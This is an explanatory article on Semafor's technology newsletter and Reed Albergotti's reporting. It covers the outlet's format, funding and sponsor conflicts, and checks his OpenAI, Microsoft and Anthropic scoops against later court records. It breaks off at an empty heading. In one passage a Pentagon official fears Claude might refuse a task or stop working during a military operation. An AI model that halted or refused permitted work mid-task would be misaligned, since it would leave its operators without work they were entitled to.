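# Semafor Technology: Reed Albergotti's newsletter and its reporting on AI companies

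## What Semafor Technology is, how its articles are built and who pays for it

Semafor Technology is a free, twice-weekly email newsletter about the technology industry, now mostly about artificial intelligence. The name also covers the news desk that writes it. The newsletter's publisher, Semafor, is a news company launched in October 2022 by Justin Smith, a former chief executive of Bloomberg Media, and Ben Smith, a former media columnist at The New York Times. The two are not related. Reed Albergotti has led the technology coverage from the start, and its best-known articles are scoops about companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

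Semafor launched with eight newsletters, an events business and more than 50 staff, according to AP's *Semafor News Site Makes Its Debut Intent On Reinventing News*. Its founders wanted to reach educated English speakers everywhere, a group Justin Smith estimated at about 200 million in Columbia Journalism Review's *Meet the Smiths* (2022). The technology newsletter is meant for a much narrower group, the people who run technology companies.

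Albergotti was an investigative reporter before he joined Semafor in 2022. He spent 12 years at The Wall Street Journal, covering beats from sports to white-collar crime, and in 2010 uncovered emails about doping on Lance Armstrong's cycling team, Talking Biz News reported when Semafor hired him. He later co-wrote a bestselling book about it, *Wheelmen*. At The Information, a technology-news site, he covered secretive companies such as Magic Leap and reported on sexual harassment in venture capital. He then covered Apple and other hardware makers for The Washington Post. Documents supported his Armstrong reporting, but his best-known Semafor scoops rely more on anonymous sources, which readers have fewer ways to check.

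Albergotti's colleagues have changed since 2023, when he shared the newsletter with Louise Matsakis. By April 2026 Semafor's *Rachyl Jones* page listed Jones as a tech reporter, with articles on chip orders, vandalised delivery robots and a jailbreak (getting an AI system to do what its safeguards should prevent). Two other reporters wrote for the technology section that autumn. *Filmmakers tout AI’s use in Hollywood at the other film festival* (Angelo, 2026) covered a festival of AI-made films in Venice, and *How AI divided New York’s democratic socialists* (Capelouto, 2026) covered a quarrel on the American left. Gina Chon oversees business and technology coverage. In early December 2026 Semafor was advertising for another technology reporter in San Francisco, at $120,000 to $175,000 a year. In the advertisement, Open Assignments' *Technology Reporter*, Semafor described the work as "big-game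 hunting" and asked for executive-level sources inside the major AI labs.

### The Semaform

Semafor writes its articles in its own template, the Semaform, which divides the text into labelled parts. Gina Chua, the executive editor at launch, thought the traditional news article was partly to blame for public distrust of the press. In *What is a Semaform, anyway?*, Chua (2022) argued that too much news mixes facts and analysis so closely that readers have trouble telling them apart, and that articles do not always present opposing views honestly. On launch day, Ben Smith (2022) also described the format as an attempt to rebuild trust by distinguishing facts from the journalist's views.

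The table shows the labels beside Albergotti's article on Elon Musk's break with OpenAI, the lead story in the newsletter of 24 March 2023.

| Label | What it should hold | The article of 24 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The News, or The Scoop | The undisputed facts | "The Scoop", from eight unnamed people |
| Know More | Further reporting and background | Present, and by far the longest part |
| The reporter's view | The reporter's own analysis, under his or her name | "Reed's View" |
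| Room for Disagreement | A counterargument | Absent |
| The View From | How the matter looks from another place or position | Absent |
| Notable | Links to good work elsewhere | Three links |

The parts Chua listed did not include "Know More". Pixel Envy's *Checking in on Semafor’s Separation of Factual Information and Analysis* pointed this out soon after launch, while discussing a Semafor article about a fake tweet and the share price of the drug maker Eli Lilly. According to the article's headline, the tweet "drove" the stock down. A claim about why a share price moved is an inference, even if a natural one, and this example shows how hard it is to keep analysis out of even plain news.

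The Scoop is an awkward label for a desk that relies on exclusives, because it separates fact from opinion without showing how well supported the facts are. Chua promised to separate "undisputed facts" from analysis, and the launch review in the Columbia Journalism Review treated The News and The Scoop as two names for the same slot. But a scoop from anonymous sources can hardly count as undisputed on the day it appears, since almost nobody has had the chance to dispute it. When Albergotti and Matsakis (2023) published the Musk article, OpenAI declined to comment and Musk did not answer a request. Readers had the word of eight people "familiar with the inside story", along with some tax documents and public statements. The story may still be right, a question the next section takes up. The same article also gives a figure for the size of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, without attribution.

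Opinion also gets into the factual parts. Know More describes "the impulsive Musk" and a "quirky, quiet Altman" (Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI). The shorter items in that issue do not use the Semaform. One calls a new social media law in Utah "draconian". Another, by Matsakis, goes straight from what happened at a congressional hearing on TikTok to what American officials ought to learn from China's censorship. None of this is scandalous, but the promised separation covers less of the newsletter than a reader of Chua's explanation would expect.

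The article also lacks a counterargument. In Reed's View, the section where he gives his opinion, Albergotti argued that Musk's quarrel with OpenAI was not really about the company's turn to profit. Musk was publicly saying more or less the opposite, and the article quotes his tweets to that effect, but nobody in it disputes Albergotti's reading. Semafor states in its advertising principles that its coverage seeks to portray "different points of view across every story". The article fell short of that on the point where a second opinion would have been most useful.

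One article from 2023 is not enough to show that Albergotti generally leaves out the Room for Disagreement section. Chua used the section well in her own piece, where she conceded that a more transparent article helps only the people who read it, so someone whose feed is full of propaganda may never see one from Semafor.

In September and October 2026 Semafor put the word "View" in front of the headlines of some of Albergotti's columns, including *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) and *The AI era will redefine business* (2026). This is arguably clearer than a label halfway down the text, because readers know what kind of article it is before they open it. But a label on the headline doesn't supply a counterargument, and labels of any kind can be decorative. Semafor's head of communications, for example, used the Semaform for the press release announcing the company's 2025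 results, *Semafor achieves profitability and record growth* (Keidan, 2026). The News section includes the phrase "meteoric growth", two View sections are given to the two founders, and there is no Room for Disagreement section.

### Readers and revenue

In March 2025, Semafor claimed on its sign-up page that over 30,000 senior technology executives read the newsletter, without explaining whom it counted as a senior executive or a reader. Its January 2026 announcement gave no newer figure for this newsletter, only a company-wide total of more than one million email subscriptions. *Semafor plans investment and expansion after celebrating first profitable year* (Tobitt, 2026) refers to one million "subscribers", but the number of people is probably lower, because someone who takes the technology, business and Washington briefings presumably counts three times.

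Semafor is free to read, though Ben Smith told Tobitt that it expects to sell subscriptions "down the road". For now, its income comes from companies that sponsor its briefings, podcasts, website and events. It sells corporate advertising, which companies buy to look good to people who make decisions. Smith distinguished this from consumer advertising, most of which has gone to Google and Meta. In 2025, its first profitable year, Semafor earned $2 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation on revenue of about $40 million. About half of the revenue came from events and half from advertising, according to Axios' *Semafor raises $30M at a $330M valuation* (2026).

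The largest event, the Semafor World Economy conference in Washington, grew from three days to five in April 2026, and the company expected more than 400 chief executives to attend. Albergotti was among the journalists on stage that month. Ben Smith insists that these are "real interviews" and that executives would rather be challenged than bored. He may well be right, but the executives who read the newsletter can also be its sources, guests at its conference and the people whose companies buy the sponsorships. Trade publications have the same overlap, but it matters more at an outlet where only sponsors pay, because it has no subscription revenue to make up for losing one it offends.

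### Investors, sponsors and conflicts of interest

Semafor's first serious conflict of interest came from an investor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided about $10 million of the roughly $25 million Semafor raised for its launch. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, within weeks of Semafor's first issue, and federal prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud.

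The trouble grew when Semafor reported that Musk had invited Bankman-Fried to roll a $100 million stake in Twitter into the company after Musk took it private. Musk denied it and accused Semafor of a conflict of interest. Blockworks' *News Startup Semafor To Return Funds Linked to FTX Founder* describes a memo of 2 December 2022 in which Justin Smith told staff that Bankman-Fried's money had not yet become equity and that he had no influence over coverage. The first claim fits Axios's later report that investors in the launch round put in money that would convert to shares at a later date. But it does little to answer the charge, because a young company that owes two-fifths of its starting capital to one man has a reason to go easy on him even if he holds no shares yet. The claim about coverage matters more, and readers had only Semafor's word for it.

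In January 2023 Justin Smith said Semafor would buy back Bankman-Fried's stake and hold the money in a separate account until the authorities advised where it should go, Reuters reported, citing The New York Times. In May 2023 Semafor raised $19 million to replace the investment, from backers including Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang and Henry Kravis of the investment firm KKR, according to Nishant (2023). That brought the total to $34 million. Semafor said it would return Bankman-Fried's money to FTX's creditors as officials directed, according to Editor & Publisher's *Semafor banks $19 million in new funding*. Axios' later history of the company's funding mentions the buyout but no payment to creditors. Albergotti's article on Musk and OpenAI came out between the January and May announcements, after Musk had attacked Semafor over its funding.

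Ownership has since become more spread out. In January 2026 Semafor raised another $30 million at a valuation of $330 million, including the new money. No single investor led the round, and none received a board seat. Kravis, David Rubenstein of Carlyle and the polling company Gallup invested again, and Penny Pritzker's investment firm was among the new investors. No backer in that round looks as dominant as Bankman-Fried was at the start.

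Sponsors are now the more pressing question because two of them are companies that Albergotti covers. In February 2024, Semafor launched Signals, a Microsoft-sponsored feed of breaking-news articles that include perspectives from other outlets. Neither company disclosed the price, but the Financial Times quoted a person familiar with the deal who called it "substantial" to Semafor's business. Signals reporters used a research tool built on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing search engine. A few minutes after they entered a subject, it returned summaries of relevant articles, in English, Spanish or Mandarin. The tool grew out of an experiment by J.D. Capelouto, then a breaking-news reporter, and the newsroom built it without Microsoft, according to Maher (2024) in *Semafor executive editor Gina Chua explains its Microsoft-sponsored ‘Signals’ format*.

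Nieman Lab asked whether Semafor started Signals for its journalistic value or because Microsoft wanted someone to make its AI tools look useful. In TheWrap's *Semafor Launches Microsoft-Sponsored AI-Assisted Breaking News Feature*, Semafor responded to worries about AI by saying that journalists would write every post and editors would verify the sources. That addresses accuracy but not Nieman Lab's question, and Semafor and Microsoft would not say which of them had approached the other about the deal. Signals was also supposed to widen the range of voices, but Maher counted 62 sources in the 12 stories on Semafor's front page that week and found that only 15 were based outside the United States, Britain and Australia. This gives the doubters some support, though the sample is small because Signals was only three days old.

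Semafor does not sell its articles to AI companies, so their money reaches it through sponsorship. In 2024 Chua was "pretty sure" that Semafor did not block the crawlers that collect text for training language models. In January 2026 Justin Smith told Singh (2026), in *Semafor hits $330 million valuation in latest fundraise to fuel global expansion*, that Semafor licensed nothing to AI platforms and blocked them from scraping its site.

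The newest sponsorship is the closest to the technology desk. On 7 October 2026 Semafor made Albergotti its first San Francisco bureau chief and gave him a weekly video and podcast series, "Future Proof", with executives, founders, policymakers and investors as guests. Roush (2026) reported the promotion and the show in *Semafor names Albergotti its San Fran bureau chief*. The show's exclusive sponsor is Google Workspace with Gemini, Google's office software combined with its AI model, according to *Semafor Names Reed Albergotti San Francisco Bureau Chief With New AI Podcast* (Katz, 2026). The Signals sponsor funded a general news feed, whereas Google is paying for a programme presented by Semafor's leading AI reporter, about an industry in which Google competes with most of the companies he covers.

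Albergotti also uses material from the show in his written coverage. A week after the announcement, he based a column on its interview with Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI company Reflection AI. His articles cover both of the show's sponsors too. In June 2026, the recent articles on his Semafor page included an interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and two pieces on Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief.

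Semafor states that advertisers "have no bearing on our editorial coverage" and that it keeps a "strict separation" between news and advertisements. Its principles require advertisements to be recognisable to readers and let Semafor reject misleading ones. They do not require an article about Google or Microsoft to mention that the company is, or has been, a sponsor, though adding a line of disclosure would take little effort. They also do not mention events, although these bring in half the revenue and Chon, who oversees the technology coverage, also "works closely with the events team". There may be nothing wrong with Chon's involvement, since the events consist largely of interviews and somebody from the newsroom has to plan them. Nobody quoted here has identified an article that Semafor softened for a sponsor.

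## The OpenAI and Microsoft scoops, checked against the later record

On 9 January 2023, about three months after Semafor's launch, Liz Hoffman and Albergotti reported that Microsoft was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT weeks earlier. *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and cited documents sent to prospective investors. Under the reported terms, venture firms would also join the round, which would value OpenAI at $29 billion, including the new money. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment, and the reporters warned that the terms could change or the deal could fall through.

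Under the unusual terms, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recouped its investment. After that, Microsoft would hold 49%, other investors another 49% and OpenAI's nonprofit parent 2%, with a cap on the profits each group of investors could collect.

Suppose OpenAI made a steady profit of $4 billion a year and Microsoft had $10 billion to recover. Microsoft would collect $3 billion a year and recover its money after three years and four months, by which time OpenAI would have earned about $13.3 billion. From then on, Microsoft would get $1.96 billion a year, the other investors together would get the same, and the nonprofit would get $80 million, until the investors reached their caps. Hoffman and Albergotti did not know whether OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud would count towards the $10 billion. If it did, Microsoft's share would drop to 49% sooner.

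The next morning, Fortune's *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) cited its own sources for an investment of "up to" $10 billion and credited Semafor for the profit terms. It differed from Semafor on the $29 billion valuation, which it attributed to a separate deal in which venture capitalists would buy shares from OpenAI employees and other insiders. The Wall Street Journal had reported that share sale first, as Hoffman and Albergotti acknowledged. Semafor may have conflated the two deals, or the investors may have used one price for both.

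Microsoft announced the investment on 23 January, calling it "multi-year" and "multi-billion dollar". As Semafor noted that day, Microsoft gave no exact size, so the announcement confirmed the deal but not the figure. It also revealed an earlier investment of up to $2 billion, closed in March 2021, that neither Semafor nor Fortune had found out about.

### What the lawsuit and the filings added

Evidence from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft later confirmed the $10 billion figure. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and dated the investment to January 2023, after talks that began the previous summer. At the trial in May 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it the largest of Microsoft's three investments in OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). OpenAI employees apparently knew of the figure in 2022,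 when Mira Murati, then a vice president there, wrote in her notes that Altman had told them they must reach $100 million in revenue to justify a further investment of up to $10 billion.

In a filing of 30 October 2025, quoted in the newsletter Deep Quarry, Microsoft said it had committed a total of $13 billion to OpenAI and had paid $11.6 billion of it. The total is consistent with the $1 billion from 2019, the $2 billion from 2021 and the $10 billion Semafor reported.

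The profit terms are harder to check. Nadella's testimony established that Microsoft was entitled to a profit share, alongside payments for cloud services and a return on its equity, but the 75% and the later 49% remain unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Microsoft is reportedly being less than truthful about its OpenAI dealings* still reported that Microsoft had "up to a 49% stake" when OpenAI's valuation had reached $500 billion. Microsoft then disclosed for the first time that its stake was 27%, or 32.5% before the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

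That doesn't show Semafor was wrong. The 49% was supposed to apply only after Microsoft had recouped its money, and OpenAI was a long way from large profits. Microsoft's accounts for the quarter to September 2025 seem to imply that OpenAI lost $11.5 billion, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. A month after that quarter ended, OpenAI's restructuring replaced the whole arrangement, so the 49% stage probably never began.

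Semafor's mention of a profit cap holds up better. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. According to a footnote, that figure would grow by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in four years. At the $1.96 billion a year in the example above, Microsoft would have needed about 47 years to collect $92 billion, so it evidently hoped for much larger profits. The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps.

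In Reed's View, Albergotti argued that the investment "isn't much of a gamble", because OpenAI would spend most of the money on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had reasoned similarly in a July 2019 email, expecting cloud revenue to be worth far more than any capped return. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. He was speaking for a defendant with an interest in stressing the risk, but he also described a drawback that Albergotti had left out, which was that Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

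Albergotti also called the deal "a huge coup for Microsoft", and he was right. The restructuring valued OpenAI at $500 billion, making Microsoft's 27% stake worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The article's counterargument looks weaker now, since the only rival it named was Stability AI. For an outside perspective, Semafor asked OpenAI's own ChatGPT to write as a Wall Street analyst, and it produced a glowing review of an investment in OpenAI.

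### The "secret history" of Musk and OpenAI

Albergotti's next large OpenAI story was about past events, which makes it easier to check. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (24 March 2023), which drew on eight unnamed sources, described how Musk had tried to take over OpenAI, which he co-founded, and then left.

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a long series of emails and text messages to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Musk and Altman both later testified under oath at trial. Each side chose its documents to suit its case, so the absence of something from either set of evidence proves little.

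The verdict of 18 May 2026 is less useful here. A nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that the jurors did not consider whether OpenAI's founders had broken promises to Musk or misused his donations. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

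| Claim in the article | Status | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Musk proposed in early 2018 to run OpenAI himself | Confirmed, date corrected | He sought control in autumn 2017; a Tesla merger was the idea of early 2018 |
| The other founders refused | Confirmed | Emails and testimony agree |
| He promised roughly $1 billion | Confirmed in outline | "As much as" $1 billion, perhaps not all from him |
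| He had paid $100 million | Corrected | $38 million to $44 million |
| His payments stopped after he left | Corrected in part | He announced a halt in 2017, but the last payment came around 2020 |
| Altman took no equity | Confirmed for direct equity | He has a small indirect interest |
| GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters | Still unknown | None |

Albergotti wrote that in early 2018 Musk told Altman OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and proposed to take it over. The first claim matches Musk's email of 31 January 2018 almost word for word: he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". But the fight over control had taken place months earlier. In September 2017 Musk was negotiating for a majority of the shares in a planned for-profit company and for the job of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would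 "change quickly". Altman testified that Musk early on wanted 90% of the equity, according to Arab News' *Musk 'wanted 90 percent' of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*.

OpenAI says that after those talks collapsed, Musk suggested merging it into Tesla, his car company. Albergotti's sources may have meant this proposal, since it too would have put Musk in charge. In its summary, OpenAI writes that Musk predicted failure in January 2018 "unless we merged into Tesla", but in the email printed below the summary, he named two ways to avoid failure, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and thought both might happen together.

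On 20 September 2017, two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas. Musk replied within minutes that this was "the final straw". Albergotti correctly reported that Brockman opposed the takeover. *The inside story of how Altman and Musk went from friends*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article on To Vima, adds that Altman won over Brockman, who then brought in Sutskever.

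Musk remembers it differently. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported his testimony that the others had gone back on an agreement and wanted as many of the shares as possible for themselves. The email of 20 September partly supports him. In it, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions, and told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. Albergotti's article includes none of this and describes Musk trying to take control while the others resist. Its account is closer to OpenAI's version than to Musk's, though that isn't enough to identify the eight people, and Musk had not answered Albergotti's request for comment.

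The article gives two versions of the billion-dollar promise to OpenAI. It first says that a group of backers including Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion together, but further down it says that Musk alone promised roughly that much. Later accounts have not fully resolved the difference. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said at its 2015 launch that Musk had committed to eventually giving as much as $1 billion. The Wall Street Journal reports that he pledged the "lion's share" of up to $1 billion. Either way, Musk promised a very large sum and did not keep his promise.

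The article's clearest error is the $100 million that Albergotti, citing people familiar with the matter, reported Musk had already contributed. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed Musk on the sum until the judge told Musk to answer. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," Musk said. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that the money consisted of quarterly donations and office rent. The Next Web reported that Musk's lawsuit put the total at roughly $44 million. OpenAI also uses the $38 million figure. The article's number was more than twice either amount.

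The wrong figure may have started with Musk. On 15 March 2023, nine days before the article appeared, he tweeted that he had donated "~$100M", and Albergotti quoted the tweet. Albergotti's sources may have repeated what they had read, in which case they did not independently confirm the figure. Musk has since defended the higher number by telling the court that his money, together with his reputation and other intangibles, was worth more than $100 million, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). But the article was about cash. Semafor's online version has an update stamp from the day of publication and carries no correction.

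Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI well before he left. In his reply of 20 September 2017, he wrote that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until the others made a firm commitment to stay. According to Daily Sabah, his last contribution came four years before the 2024 lawsuit, around 2020, which was two years after he left. The late payments might have been for rent, though the reports of the testimony do not say so. Albergotti was right that Musk withheld most of the money he had promised, but the payments stopped less abruptly than the article suggests.

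He also overstated the effect of the halt, writing that it left OpenAI with "no ability to pay" for training AI models on supercomputers. In December 2018, ten months after Musk's departure, Altman emailed him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". OpenAI did lack the billions it wanted for the largest models, but Musk's full pledge, spread over several years, would not have supplied them. Musk told Altman and the others that same month that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

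In the newsletter version of *The secret history of Musk, Altman, and OpenAI*, Albergotti (2023) wrote that Musk "helped spur" OpenAI's turn to profit by reneging on his pledge. The emails show that the idea came earlier. In July 2017, while Musk was still funding OpenAI, Brockman sent him a plan for it to become a for-profit in 2018. That September, Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, to serve as the new structure.

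Part of Albergotti's explanation may still be right. After the talks failed, Altman said he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and in January 2018 Brockman still wanted to "try our best to remain a non-profit". The missing donations could have helped revive the for-profit plan, which the founders had already considered and shelved. Albergotti's eight sources either did not know or did not share the most newsworthy fact in the emails, that Musk had backed a for-profit OpenAI and set up a company for it.

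**Altman's equity.** When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, Altman took no shares. Semafor's online article credits The Information with reporting this first, but the newsletter version doesn't. The trial confirmed that he holds no direct equity but also revealed a small indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. In Reed's View, Albergotti had gone further than the reporting and written that Altman "does not own even a tiny piece of OpenAI". Altman also left out the indirect interest when he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity, and Musk's lawyer challenged him about it in court, according to The Mendocino Voice.

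The article reports, without attribution, that GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The emails and testimony described here contain no evidence about the model's size, so readers still have no good reason to rely on the figure.

### Albergotti's reading of the quarrel, and his forecasts

Albergotti attributed Musk's quarrel over OpenAI more to wounded pride than to the company's turn to profit, because Musk had left before it became the hottest company in technology. He thought ego and power played a part, as did a genuine wish to introduce AI safely.

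The 2017 emails are the best evidence for this. Musk negotiated for majority ownership of a for-profit OpenAI, so he can hardly have objected to profit as such, and he does not claim to have. He testified that he could accept a for-profit arm that served the nonprofit and capped its investors' returns, and that his complaint was that "the for-profit has become the main thing". He also said he had known of the early talks about a for-profit but that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026).

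Musk was complaining about OpenAI before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, which weakens Albergotti's explanation that the quarrel came from envy of ChatGPT's success. In September 2020 Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". On 23 October 2022, five weeks before the launch, Altman was working out a reply to a message from Musk about the company's direction and Musk's lack of shares in it. Altman replied "I agree this feels bad" and renewed an old offer of equity. Musk told the court that an offer of this kind "felt like a bribe".

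However, Musk did not sue until 2024, when he already had a competing company, xAI. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Envy may well explain why the quarrel grew so large, but it does not explain how it began, and Albergotti was too quick to dismiss the reason Musk gave publicly.

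His forecast about Musk's new company, xAI, was sound. He wrote that Musk would be "coming from behind" and that Twitter would distract him. Two years later, the Wall Street Journal judged that xAI lagged well behind OpenAI in technology and market impact.

The forecast that Altman "won't make any money on his new startup" is still unresolved. In an interview published in October 2026, Altman described his stake as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). The stake will be worth something if OpenAI goes public, so the forecast is unlikely to prove literally true. Altman also called his decision not to take stock a mistake, because it had made people distrust him. Albergotti had reported an early sign of this in 2023, when he wrote that the decision put off some potential investors.

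It is less clear whether Altman has profited from OpenAI in other ways. At the end of 2025 he had stakes worth more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with it, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The court document listing these stakes does not show how much of their value came from dealings with OpenAI. In 2023 Albergotti took Altman's lack of OpenAI shares as a sign that for him "it's not about money", and did not ask what else Altman owned.

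## The scoops on Anthropic and the US government

Semafor's scoops about the Trump administration and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, are harder to check than the OpenAI story, much of which court evidence eventually settled. They mostly concern private conversations, usually described by parties to the dispute.

### The surveillance limits

Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, reported on 17 September that Anthropic's restrictions on law enforcement use of its models had "deepened hostility" to the company inside the administration. Two anonymous senior officials told him that contractors working with federal law enforcement had asked for exceptions to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic had refused to grant exceptions for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic declined to comment.

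The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, for political reasons. Albergotti partly supported them by comparing Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's. Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance", whereas OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that the police may carry out authorised monitoring. Contractors whose requests were refused could not always easily switch to a competitor because, the officials said, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work.

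Semafor seems to have changed the text after publication. In the current version, Albergotti describes Anthropic's position as one "which has long been in effect". That phrase is missing from a copy of the passage that a reader pasted into a forum thread, *Anthropic refused US federal law enforcement requests to use its AI models*, but the rest of the wording is the same. The reader could have cut the phrase, but there is no obvious reason to do so. Semafor's page is marked as updated at 7:21 that morning, with no note about what changed.

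The addition helps Anthropic because readers of the earlier text could easily have thought the restriction was new. An official who accuses a company of playing politics with its rules has a weaker case if the company has long applied the same rule.

Nobody has confirmed the refused requests on the record, and Albergotti named no contractor. But the underlying disagreement was real, and by February 2026 Anthropic was openly insisting on limits for military customers on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Albergotti had warned in passing that the company's politics could hurt its government business, and that happened the same month.

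### The conversation after the Maduro raid

In early January 2026, US forces seized Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens in software made by Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the military. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, traced the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic to a regular check-in between Anthropic and Palantir soon afterwards. An Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive, who gathered that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon.

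The source for this was a senior Defense Department official, so readers got the official's account of a Palantir executive's impression of what someone at Anthropic had meant. Albergotti also cited "several people briefed on the matter", but only for the claim that the exchange led to the rupture.

Anthropic's spokesman called the account "false". He then said, more narrowly, that the company had not discussed the matter with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". This second denial does not rule out that someone at Anthropic brought up the raid on a routine call, which is roughly where Albergotti placed the conversation.

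Axios had published the core of the story a couple of days earlier. Its article *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* cited a senior administration official, who said an Anthropic executive had contacted Palantir to ask whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. Albergotti added the scheduled check-in and the executive's report to the Pentagon. The check-in makes Anthropic look a little better, since mentioning the news at a scheduled meeting is less pointed than contacting Palantir specifically to ask. The two outlets may have spoken to the same official, or to two officials who had heard the same story, so their agreement is weak evidence.

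Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the story under his own name on a podcast on 6 March. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael feared Claude might refuse a task or stop working during the next such operation, and that he raised the concern with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. His account confirms that Pentagon leaders heard about the inquiry and were alarmed. It is weak evidence of what the Anthropic employee said, because the Pentagon heard about that from Palantir.

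Palantir could clear this up, but its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews that he did not want to "out conversations" (*Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, 2026). Anthropic repeated its denial, this time mentioning Palantir by name.

In Reed's View, Albergotti wrote that Claude "played no meaningful role" in the raid because it was not yet good enough, and that people at Palantir had told him language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customised application. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Michael, who described Anthropic as "deeply embedded" in the department and was frightened of losing it. A component can be a small share of a program and still be difficult to replace, which may be why Albergotti drew the wrong conclusion from the Palantir figure.

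### The missile question and the blacklisting

A week later, Albergotti himself weakened the idea that the raid had started the dispute. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) described an argument between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in early December, a month before US forces went into Venezuela. The check-in with Palantir may have worsened an existing dispute.

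Michael had asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its ban on using its models with autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and the models could stop them.

People "familiar with the administration" told Albergotti that Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, which outraged Michael. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have allowed missile defence.

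Both accounts could be partly true. Amodei may have given a clumsy answer aloud while the company's contract drafts already contained the exception. Dated copies of the drafts would show whether they did, but the rest depends on the memories of people who were by then openly fighting. Albergotti handled this well by giving both versions, saying which side each came from, and adding that Amodei had repeated the missile-defence offer to Hegseth that same day, 24 February.

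The Hegseth meeting ended with an ultimatum that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of its models by 5:01 pm that Friday. If it refused, a senior Pentagon official told Albergotti, Hegseth would use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. He would also label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would keep its products out of government work even when another contractor supplied them. The two threats are an odd combination, since the first would force Anthropic to keep supplying the military and the second would ban it from doing so.

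Albergotti predicted that the Pentagon would most likely force Anthropic to comply under the Act. Instead, after the talks failed, Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth imposed the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic sued.

The unnamed official proved more accurate than Albergotti. The label was imposed as threatened, and the official was also right that rival companies were close to agreements for classified work. By early March OpenAI had a deal and Musk's xAI had agreed to take part, although the Pentagon was still trying to bring in Google. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war on Iran, as Ma reported.

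Anthropic was still contesting the designation in June. Relations between Trump and Amodei had apparently improved by September, when they had a private dinner, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

### The cancelled executive order

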